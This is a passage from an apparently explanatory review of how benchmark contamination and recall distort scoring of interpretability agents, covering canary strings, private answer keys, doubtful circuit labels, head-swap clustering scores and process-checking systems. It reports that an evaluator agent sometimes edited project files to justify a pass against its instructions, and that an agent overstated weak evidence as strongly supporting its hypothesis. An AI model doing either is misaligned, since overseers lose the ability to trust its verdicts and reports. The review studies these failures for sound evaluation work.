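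Answer keys for interpretability benchmarks are much too small for these methods. The six circuits that Haklay and colleagues used have 143 components and 25 published descriptions in total, while Zarzecki and colleagues ran the final test for LLM Dataset Inference on at least 1,000 texts. These detectors also need the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, which developers of closed models may not provide. They also look for particular texts, but a model could have learned the IOI circuit from many different tutorials. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, notes that string-matching detectors become less reliable when the leaked text is a paraphrase, and that no detector can guarantee that a benchmark will stay uncontaminated.

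Another control is to reword the questions and see whether the score falls. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) reports that this caught 62–86% of deliberately contaminated models, depending on how the leak occurred, without flagging any clean ones. But the method needed an uncontaminated version of the same base model for comparison. On one benchmark, rewording made the questions harder, so even clean models lost about 21 percentage points. Researchers outside Anthropic can't make this comparison for agents built on Claude, because they have no access to a version of Claude that wasn't trained on text about IOI.

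### Canary strings

Benchmark makers can also ask developers not to train on their data. To mark the data, they put a canary string, which is a long, unique code, in every benchmark file so developers can find and remove those files before training. Outsiders can later ask a model to complete the string. If it succeeds, its training data included some text containing the string.

The blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that several well-known models, including GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, can reproduce canary strings. Google has confirmed that it looks for the benchmark questions themselves instead of filtering by canary. The post argues that this is weaker because it misses benchmarks that Google didn't think of and discussions of their answers. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google's method is stronger, since it also catches questions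 copied into pages without a canary, but that they would prefer to use both.

Reproducing a canary string doesn't prove that a model has seen the answers, because people also include the string in blog posts about evaluation. A model that can't reproduce the string may still have seen the answers. Canaries would do little for the published circuits, because adding a string to a new benchmark's files doesn't remove copies of them elsewhere. They are more useful for new material, such as the component descriptions in AgenticInterpBench, as long as people who quote the answers include the string too.

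### Keeping the answers private

A private answer key doesn't depend on developers' cooperation. In the study of biological tools, Muthupandiyan and colleagues kept the test data and scoring code on a separate machine the agent could not reach. Before scoring, they stopped all of the agent's processes and checked that its submitted files had not changed. These steps prevent an agent from reading the key during a run or tampering with its work afterwards.

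Keeping a benchmark's answers private helps only if they haven't already been published, as the list of attention heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit has been. Even an unpublished answer may be easy to guess. A private answer key also makes it harder for others to find grading errors. Releasing the answers after each round of testing solves that problem, but the benchmark's developers then have to write new ones for the next round and treat every released set as contaminated.

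A benchmark can partly leak even before its release. Testing a closed model through its developer's service sends the developer the prompts and experimental results, along with the agent's correct explanations. The benchmark's makers should therefore check whether the developer may train on that data.

### Which of these have researchers tried on interpretability agents?

Most of these controls have had only a small trial on interpretability agents, or none that anyone seems to have published.

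| Control | Use with interpretability agents |
|---|---|
| Asking directly for the answer | Haklay and colleagues tried it on two circuits |
| No-experiment baseline | Borrowed from astrophysics |
| Repeated audit of each answer | Borrowed from the study of scientific laws |
| Altered targets | Proposed for circuits, but borrowed from other sciences so far |
| Recognising an anonymised source | Borrowed from social science |
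| Transcript screening | Haklay and colleagues looked for signs of recognition, without a systematic count |
| Target newer than the model | One arithmetic circuit with ten components |
| Statistical detectors and canary strings | Borrowed from general language-model benchmarks |
| Private answers | Tried in the trojan competition, where entrants could use any method |

Haklay and colleagues came closest to a no-experiment baseline for a circuit agent when they shuffled all the experimental results. That run probably underestimates how well the agent would do without experiments, because false data can mislead an agent that would have guessed correctly with no data. The examples-only agent in *FIND* isn't a no-experiment baseline either, because its examples were evidence about the hidden function.

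The two most useful missing controls would also take little compute. A no-experiment baseline for the six published circuits needs 143 short prompts per repetition, one for each component, and five recall attempts per circuit add another 30. By comparison, the original agent made thousands of tool calls.

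## Can an explanation be scored without a published answer?

Some of the published answers are doubtful, and a no-experiment baseline does not change them. Researchers have therefore tried scoring explanations against the target model itself, and scoring the work behind an explanation instead of its conclusion.

### Labels that fit loosely

The published roles for IOI in Pythia-160M come from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They wanted to follow circuits through training in models of many sizes, so they looked for roles that other researchers had already described. They used a fast algorithm to find a small set of connections that kept at least 80% of a model's performance, then used existing measures to score how strongly each head played a known role. In the benchmark's version of this circuit, head 2.6 is the only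 previous token head, so it should attend to the token just before the current one.

Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently find that pattern. They then ran the head on 150 examples from the Pile, a large collection of varied text, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. Random attention would rarely reach that rate in a long text, so the label has some basis, but it doesn't fit most of the examples.

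The Entity Tracking circuit has a larger problem. Haklay and colleagues used 500 examples to run three tests on each of its 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are meant to copy the right object to the output. They measured how often the head attended most to the right object, how often the logit lens ranked a wrong object from the prompt first, and how often patching the head raised the right object's probability by at least 1%. A good value fetcher should score high on the first test and low on the other two.

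| Head | Attended most to the right object | Ranked a wrong object first | Patching helped the right object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 | 89% | 2% | 4% |
| 29.7 | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| 24.5 | 17% | 66% | 18% |
| 14.13 | 2% | 0% | 11% |

Head 18.3 fits its label well, but head 24.5 attended most to the right object only slightly more often than chance (14% for a typical prompt with seven objects). Of the 40 heads, 28 attended most to the right object in fewer than half of the examples. The patching results fit the published account better, since no head's removal helped the right answer more than 18% of the time. The label may still describe the group as a whole, but the benchmark scores each head separately.

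### Incomplete and competing answers

A published answer can also be incomplete. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the published IOI circuit for GPT-2 small explains the model's mistakes. They replaced the outputs of all heads outside the circuit with averages and compared the circuit's choice of name with the full model's. The two agreed on 99.5% of the sentences that GPT-2 got right and on 15% of those it got wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 85% of the sentences that GPT-2 got wrong.

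Zhang and colleagues then searched for missing heads and added 63 pairs of a head and a token position. GPT-2 made 225 errors on 26,000 new sentences, and the additions raised the share of those errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Some of the restored heads changed where the S-inhibition heads and name movers attended, which in one sentence made the model answer "Courtney" instead of "Sara". An agent that perfectly explained the 18 heads on the benchmark's list would therefore explain GPT-2's correct answers on IOI but few of its errors.

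Sometimes researchers disagree about the mechanism. *A Toy Model of Universality*, by Chughtai and colleagues, explained how small networks learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as the ways of reordering five items. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) recreated the setup exactly and reached different conclusions, and *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) followed up on both. A benchmark that used the first paper as its answer key would have marked the second paper's explanation wrong.

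There may be no single right answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small networks several different circuits can reproduce a model's behaviour perfectly, and that one circuit can have several valid interpretations. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) extends part of this to pretrained language models answering ordinary questions. Alternative groups of neurons were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Two standard ways of removing neurons, setting them to zero and substituting activations from other inputs, gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

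Even when everyone agrees on the circuit, the right description depends on how much detail is wanted. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that a circuit is trivially a faithful but useless interpretation of itself, and that each level of detail gives a different interpretation. For example, "copies the recipient's name" and "copies whichever name it attends to" could both be fair accounts of head 9.9.

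### When the agent is right and the key is wrong

An agent can lose marks for describing a head correctly. Head 2.6 is one of 14 in its circuit, so if the judge matched an accurate description of it to another role, component functionality accuracy would fall by seven percentage points. In Entity Tracking, the 28 heads that only loosely fit the label "value fetcher" make up 44% of the answer key. Describing them accurately would usually lower the score by less than 44 points, because the judge has to choose one of four descriptions and might choose "value fetcher" anyway.

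Doubtful labels could also help detect recall, though no one seems to have tested this. If an agent calls head 2.6 a previous token head when its own attention readings mostly don't support that, it may have remembered the published label. It may also have guessed, since many early heads do attend to the previous token. Repeating an unusual label would therefore be stronger evidence of recall than repeating a common one. A benchmark's makers could measure in advance how well each label fits, then count how often agents repeat the ones that fit badly.

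On head 2.6, the agent's experiments led it to disagree with the published label, and the larger test supported the agent's explanation. This suggests that the agent relied on its data. However, no one checked whether Claude Opus 4.1 could recall the Pythia circuit. If the model had never learned the label, the disagreement doesn't show that the agent favoured its data over its memory.

### Swapping one head for another

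Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't use a published answer. It is based on the idea that if two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output.

They exchange the query and key matrices (where a head attends) and, separately, the value and output matrices (what it writes). For each exchange, they compare the model's next-token probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$) using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

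$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The square root of the JSD is a distance, which is zero if the exchange changes nothing. If a swap lowered the probability of "Mary" from 90% to 50% and "John" took up the rest, the distance would be about 0.32 with natural logarithms. The distance between two heads is the average over the two exchanges:

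$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1,h_2)}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}(h_1,h_2)}\Big)$$

They measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 examples of the task, then used the distances to score the agent's clusters. The silhouette score of a head compares its average distance $a$ to the other heads in its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

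$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

It runs from −1 to 1, and a head alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The score for a whole grouping is the average of its heads' scores.

This example uses invented distances for two name mover heads (9.9 and 10.0) and the negative name mover head (10.7). All three attend to names, but 10.7 has the opposite effect on the output, so swapping its value and output matrices with a name mover's should do the most damage.

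| Pair | Query–key swap | Value–output swap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 and 10.0 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 9.9 and 10.7 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 10.0 and 10.7 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

If the agent groups the two name movers and leaves 10.7 by itself, head 9.9 scores $(0.30-0.10)/0.30\approx0.67$, head 10.0 scores $(0.40-0.10)/0.40=0.75$, and 10.7 scores 0, for an average of 0.47. If the agent instead groups 9.9 with 10.7, head 9.9 scores −0.67, 10.7 scores 0.25, and 10.0 scores 0, for an average of −0.14. The calculation does not depend on what Wang and colleagues wrote about the heads.

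### How the clusters scored

Haklay and colleagues scored the published clusters, the agent's clusters, the one-shot system's clusters, and random clusters of similar sizes. They left out Greater-Than because its heads all belong to one published cluster. The last column gives the Kendall correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its component assignment accuracy, which measures agreement with the published clusters.

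| Task | Random | Published | Agent, mean (best) | One-shot, mean (best) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Entity Tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

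The published clusters scored higher than random ones on every task, so the distances reflect some of what the heads do. But the highest score for any published clustering is 0.21 out of 1, and the score for Colored Objects is barely above zero. On three of the five tasks, the agent's best grouping scored higher than the published one.

A Kendall correlation compares runs in pairs. Ignoring ties, 0.74 means the grouping with the higher silhouette score also agreed better with the published clusters in about 87% of pairs. For IOI in Pythia-160M, the figure is 52%, which is no better than chance. The other four correlations are statistically significant, but each component analysis was used for five clusterings, so the runs are not independent and the evidence is probably weaker than it looks.

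The published Pythia clusters may be partly responsible for the failure there. Four of the seven contain a single head, which gets a silhouette score of 0 regardless of its behavior. Two of those four are copy suppression heads, which lower the score of a name that the model is already likely to predict. Head 9.5 lowers the score of the right name and head 8.9 that of the wrong one, so they are in separate published clusters. It would be reasonable for an agent to group them by what they do rather than by whether they help the model choose the right name, but it would lose marks for assignment.

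The test has some weaknesses. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output will barely change it, so unimportant heads will look alike even if their functions differ. Heads in different layers also read different versions of the residual stream, so a head might stop working when moved to another layer, even if the head it replaces does the same job. This could affect the published duplicate token heads, for instance, which are in layers 0 and 3.

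More fundamentally, the test scores how an explanation groups components, not how it describes them. An agent could group the three name movers together, describe them as punctuation detectors, and keep its silhouette score. An agent that recited the published IOI clusters from memory would score 0.21, which is better than any of the real agent's runs on that task. The swap test is therefore more useful for choosing among several runs on a new circuit, where there is no published grouping to recite. Haklay and colleagues suggest using it to choose among runs and present it as a proof of concept.

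### Scoring what an explanation predicts

An evaluator can score an explanation by checking what follows from it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does this for explanations of a language model's behaviour, using experiments that change the prompt and show whether the behaviour changes too. The paper concedes that anyone who can query the model could run the experiment directly, so a good score has no practical value in itself. It argues that interpretability tools are most needed where nobody can check the answer, and that a tool that fails on checkable questions is unlikely to succeed on uncheckable ones. This argument holds only to the extent that the causes that changing a prompt can reveal resemble the ones people want the tools to find.

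The same approach would work for attention heads. The agent described head 9.9 as active for human recipients and inactive for companies. An evaluator could write new sentences about people and companies, have a second model predict the head's attention from the description alone, and compare the predictions with the real weights. A recalled description of a name mover would score well on the sentences about people. The claim about companies goes beyond the published account, so scoring such claims separately could credit findings that an agent is unlikely to have remembered.

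Predicting the model's mistakes would be another good test of an explanation. An agent that recited the published IOI circuit would miss most of them, as the circuit itself does. The scoring would need a control, because when Zhang and colleagues tried simpler repairs to the circuit, merely shifting its output towards the repeated name reproduced at least as many errors. Only an explanation that predicts the errors better than this shift does has identified something about why the model gets particular sentences wrong.

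### Checking the work behind the answer

Another approach is to examine how the agent reached its conclusion. *MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025), an early account of a system that does this, includes a replication of IOI. The model may have seen similar circuits in training, so the researchers expected invented reasoning to be especially likely there. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents the full version.

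MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code. It receives a project's plan, code, data and final report, along with a guide to the code, and applies 23 pass-or-fail checks. One agent compares the documents with the code and the recorded results. Another repeats the experiments in a fresh session without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the conclusions, and a third compares the new results with the old ones. A fourth gets up to three attempts to show that the finding holds on another model or on new data. The whole evaluation runs three times, and a check counts as passed only if the project passes it every time.

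Bai and colleagues tried it on 30 projects. Agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating known results and ten investigating open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

| Part of the evaluation | Checks | What they cover | Projects with a failure | Agreement with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 9 | Whether the plan, code, results and conclusions match | 80% | 89% |
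| Reproducibility | 11 | Whether the code runs and a repeat gives the same results | 93% | 81% |
| Generalizability | 3 | Whether the finding or method works elsewhere | 10% | 81% |

The high failure rates come partly from strict rules. A project fails on reproducibility if any block of code produces an error, even if the agent fixed it in the next block. In 37% of projects, the repeated numbers differed from the originals by more than 5%, but the conclusions changed in only 3% of projects. The low failure rate for generalizability is weaker evidence than it seems, because one successful example is enough to pass.

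MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts had identified, plus 51 that they had missed. One of the extra problems was in an agent's replication of the Acronyms circuit. The agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but repeating the experiment gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. A version of MechEvalAgent that could read the report but not run the code still agreed with the experts on coherence 85% of the time, but its agreement on reproducibility fell to 26%. The experts were three of the paper's own authors, one per project, so outsiders need to confirm the agreement figures.

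The case most relevant to recall is an agent's replication of IOI. The agent kept only its proposed circuit and measured the margin between the two names at −4.2% of the full model's, meaning that the wrong name came out slightly ahead on average. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found kept 87% of the margin. The agent nonetheless reported that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest that it may have been repeating a conclusion memorised in training. Ordinary overclaiming would look the same, but in either case the report could have received full marks if it were scored on agreement with the published account.

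MechEvalAgent also checks for memorised information, but only in the repeated experiment. The check stops the replicating agent from filling gaps with what it remembers. It can't show whether the original agent already knew the answer.

The evaluator also needs to be monitored. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this, and it tended to resolve unclear cases in the project's favour. Bai and colleagues added stricter file controls and state that a pass does not guarantee good research. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes a similar system, ReAgent, which checks the claims in agent-written papers against their code and runs.

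### Running experiments to confirm a memory

Suppose an agent remembers that head 9.9 in GPT-2 small is a name mover. It states this as a hypothesis, patches the head, sees the margin between the names fall, and reports a confirmed finding. The code runs, the numbers reproduce, and the conclusion follows from the evidence. The agent has done nothing wrong, and its report should satisfy a user who only wants a correct account of the model. But the report gives little indication of how well the agent would do on a network that nobody has explained.

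Scores for good research practice may even favour such an agent. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's log without a reference answer. A judge model extracts the agent's statements and actions, each with an exact quotation that a program verifies. The program then links each statement to the experiments that tested it, and only the result of an executed action can support or refute a statement. Most scores are the fraction of situations in the log calling for a certain response, such as reading an experiment's result, in which the agent gave that response.

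This is a good defence against empty claims, which are common. Ríos-García and colleagues found that 53% of their science agents' transcripts contained hypotheses that no experiment was designed to test. Shi and colleagues scored 119 runs in machine learning and chip design, and found that only 16–29% of the experiments that agents described as improvements had improved on the run's best result.

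This way of scoring is a weaker defence against recall. One measure of competence is the share of an agent's initial beliefs, stated before it has any evidence, that its first test confirms. An agent that had memorised a circuit would score extremely well on this measure. Its patching experiments would also count as informative, since each would be the first to support a stated belief. None of its ideas would be contradicted, so there would be nothing to count when measuring how it responds to contradiction.

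The same measure could also help detect contamination. An agent that is discovering a circuit rather than recalling it should often be wrong at first, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about head 16.1 in the arithmetic circuit. If an agent's first hypotheses about a famous circuit are right far more often than its first hypotheses about obscure ones of similar difficulty, recall is a likely reason. This would only work for agents that state their hypotheses early, since a log that omits an agent's reasoning could also omit signs of recall. In the machine-learning runs that Shi and colleagues examined, GPT-5.5 stated 43% of its ideas before or as it launched the first experiment that tested them, while Claude Opus 5 did so for 2%.

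Judge models can do somewhat better with the right instructions. Zhang and Li gave judges the biology agents' analyses along with the original answer key. When the data had been reversed, the judges chose correctly only about 10% of the time between a run that followed the data and one that ignored it. When told to grade whether the answer rested on the data, they preferred the run that followed the data more than 70% of the time.

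That improvement depends on data that contradict the remembered answer. On an ordinary copy of GPT-2 small, correctly remembering the published circuit and running a sound experiment lead to the same report, so a judge finds no conflict. Process checks would reveal more on an altered network, such as the one proposed earlier with heads 10.0 and 10.7 swapped. If an agent's label for 10.0 contradicted its own patching results, MechEvalAgent's coherence checks should catch the contradiction without the published circuit.
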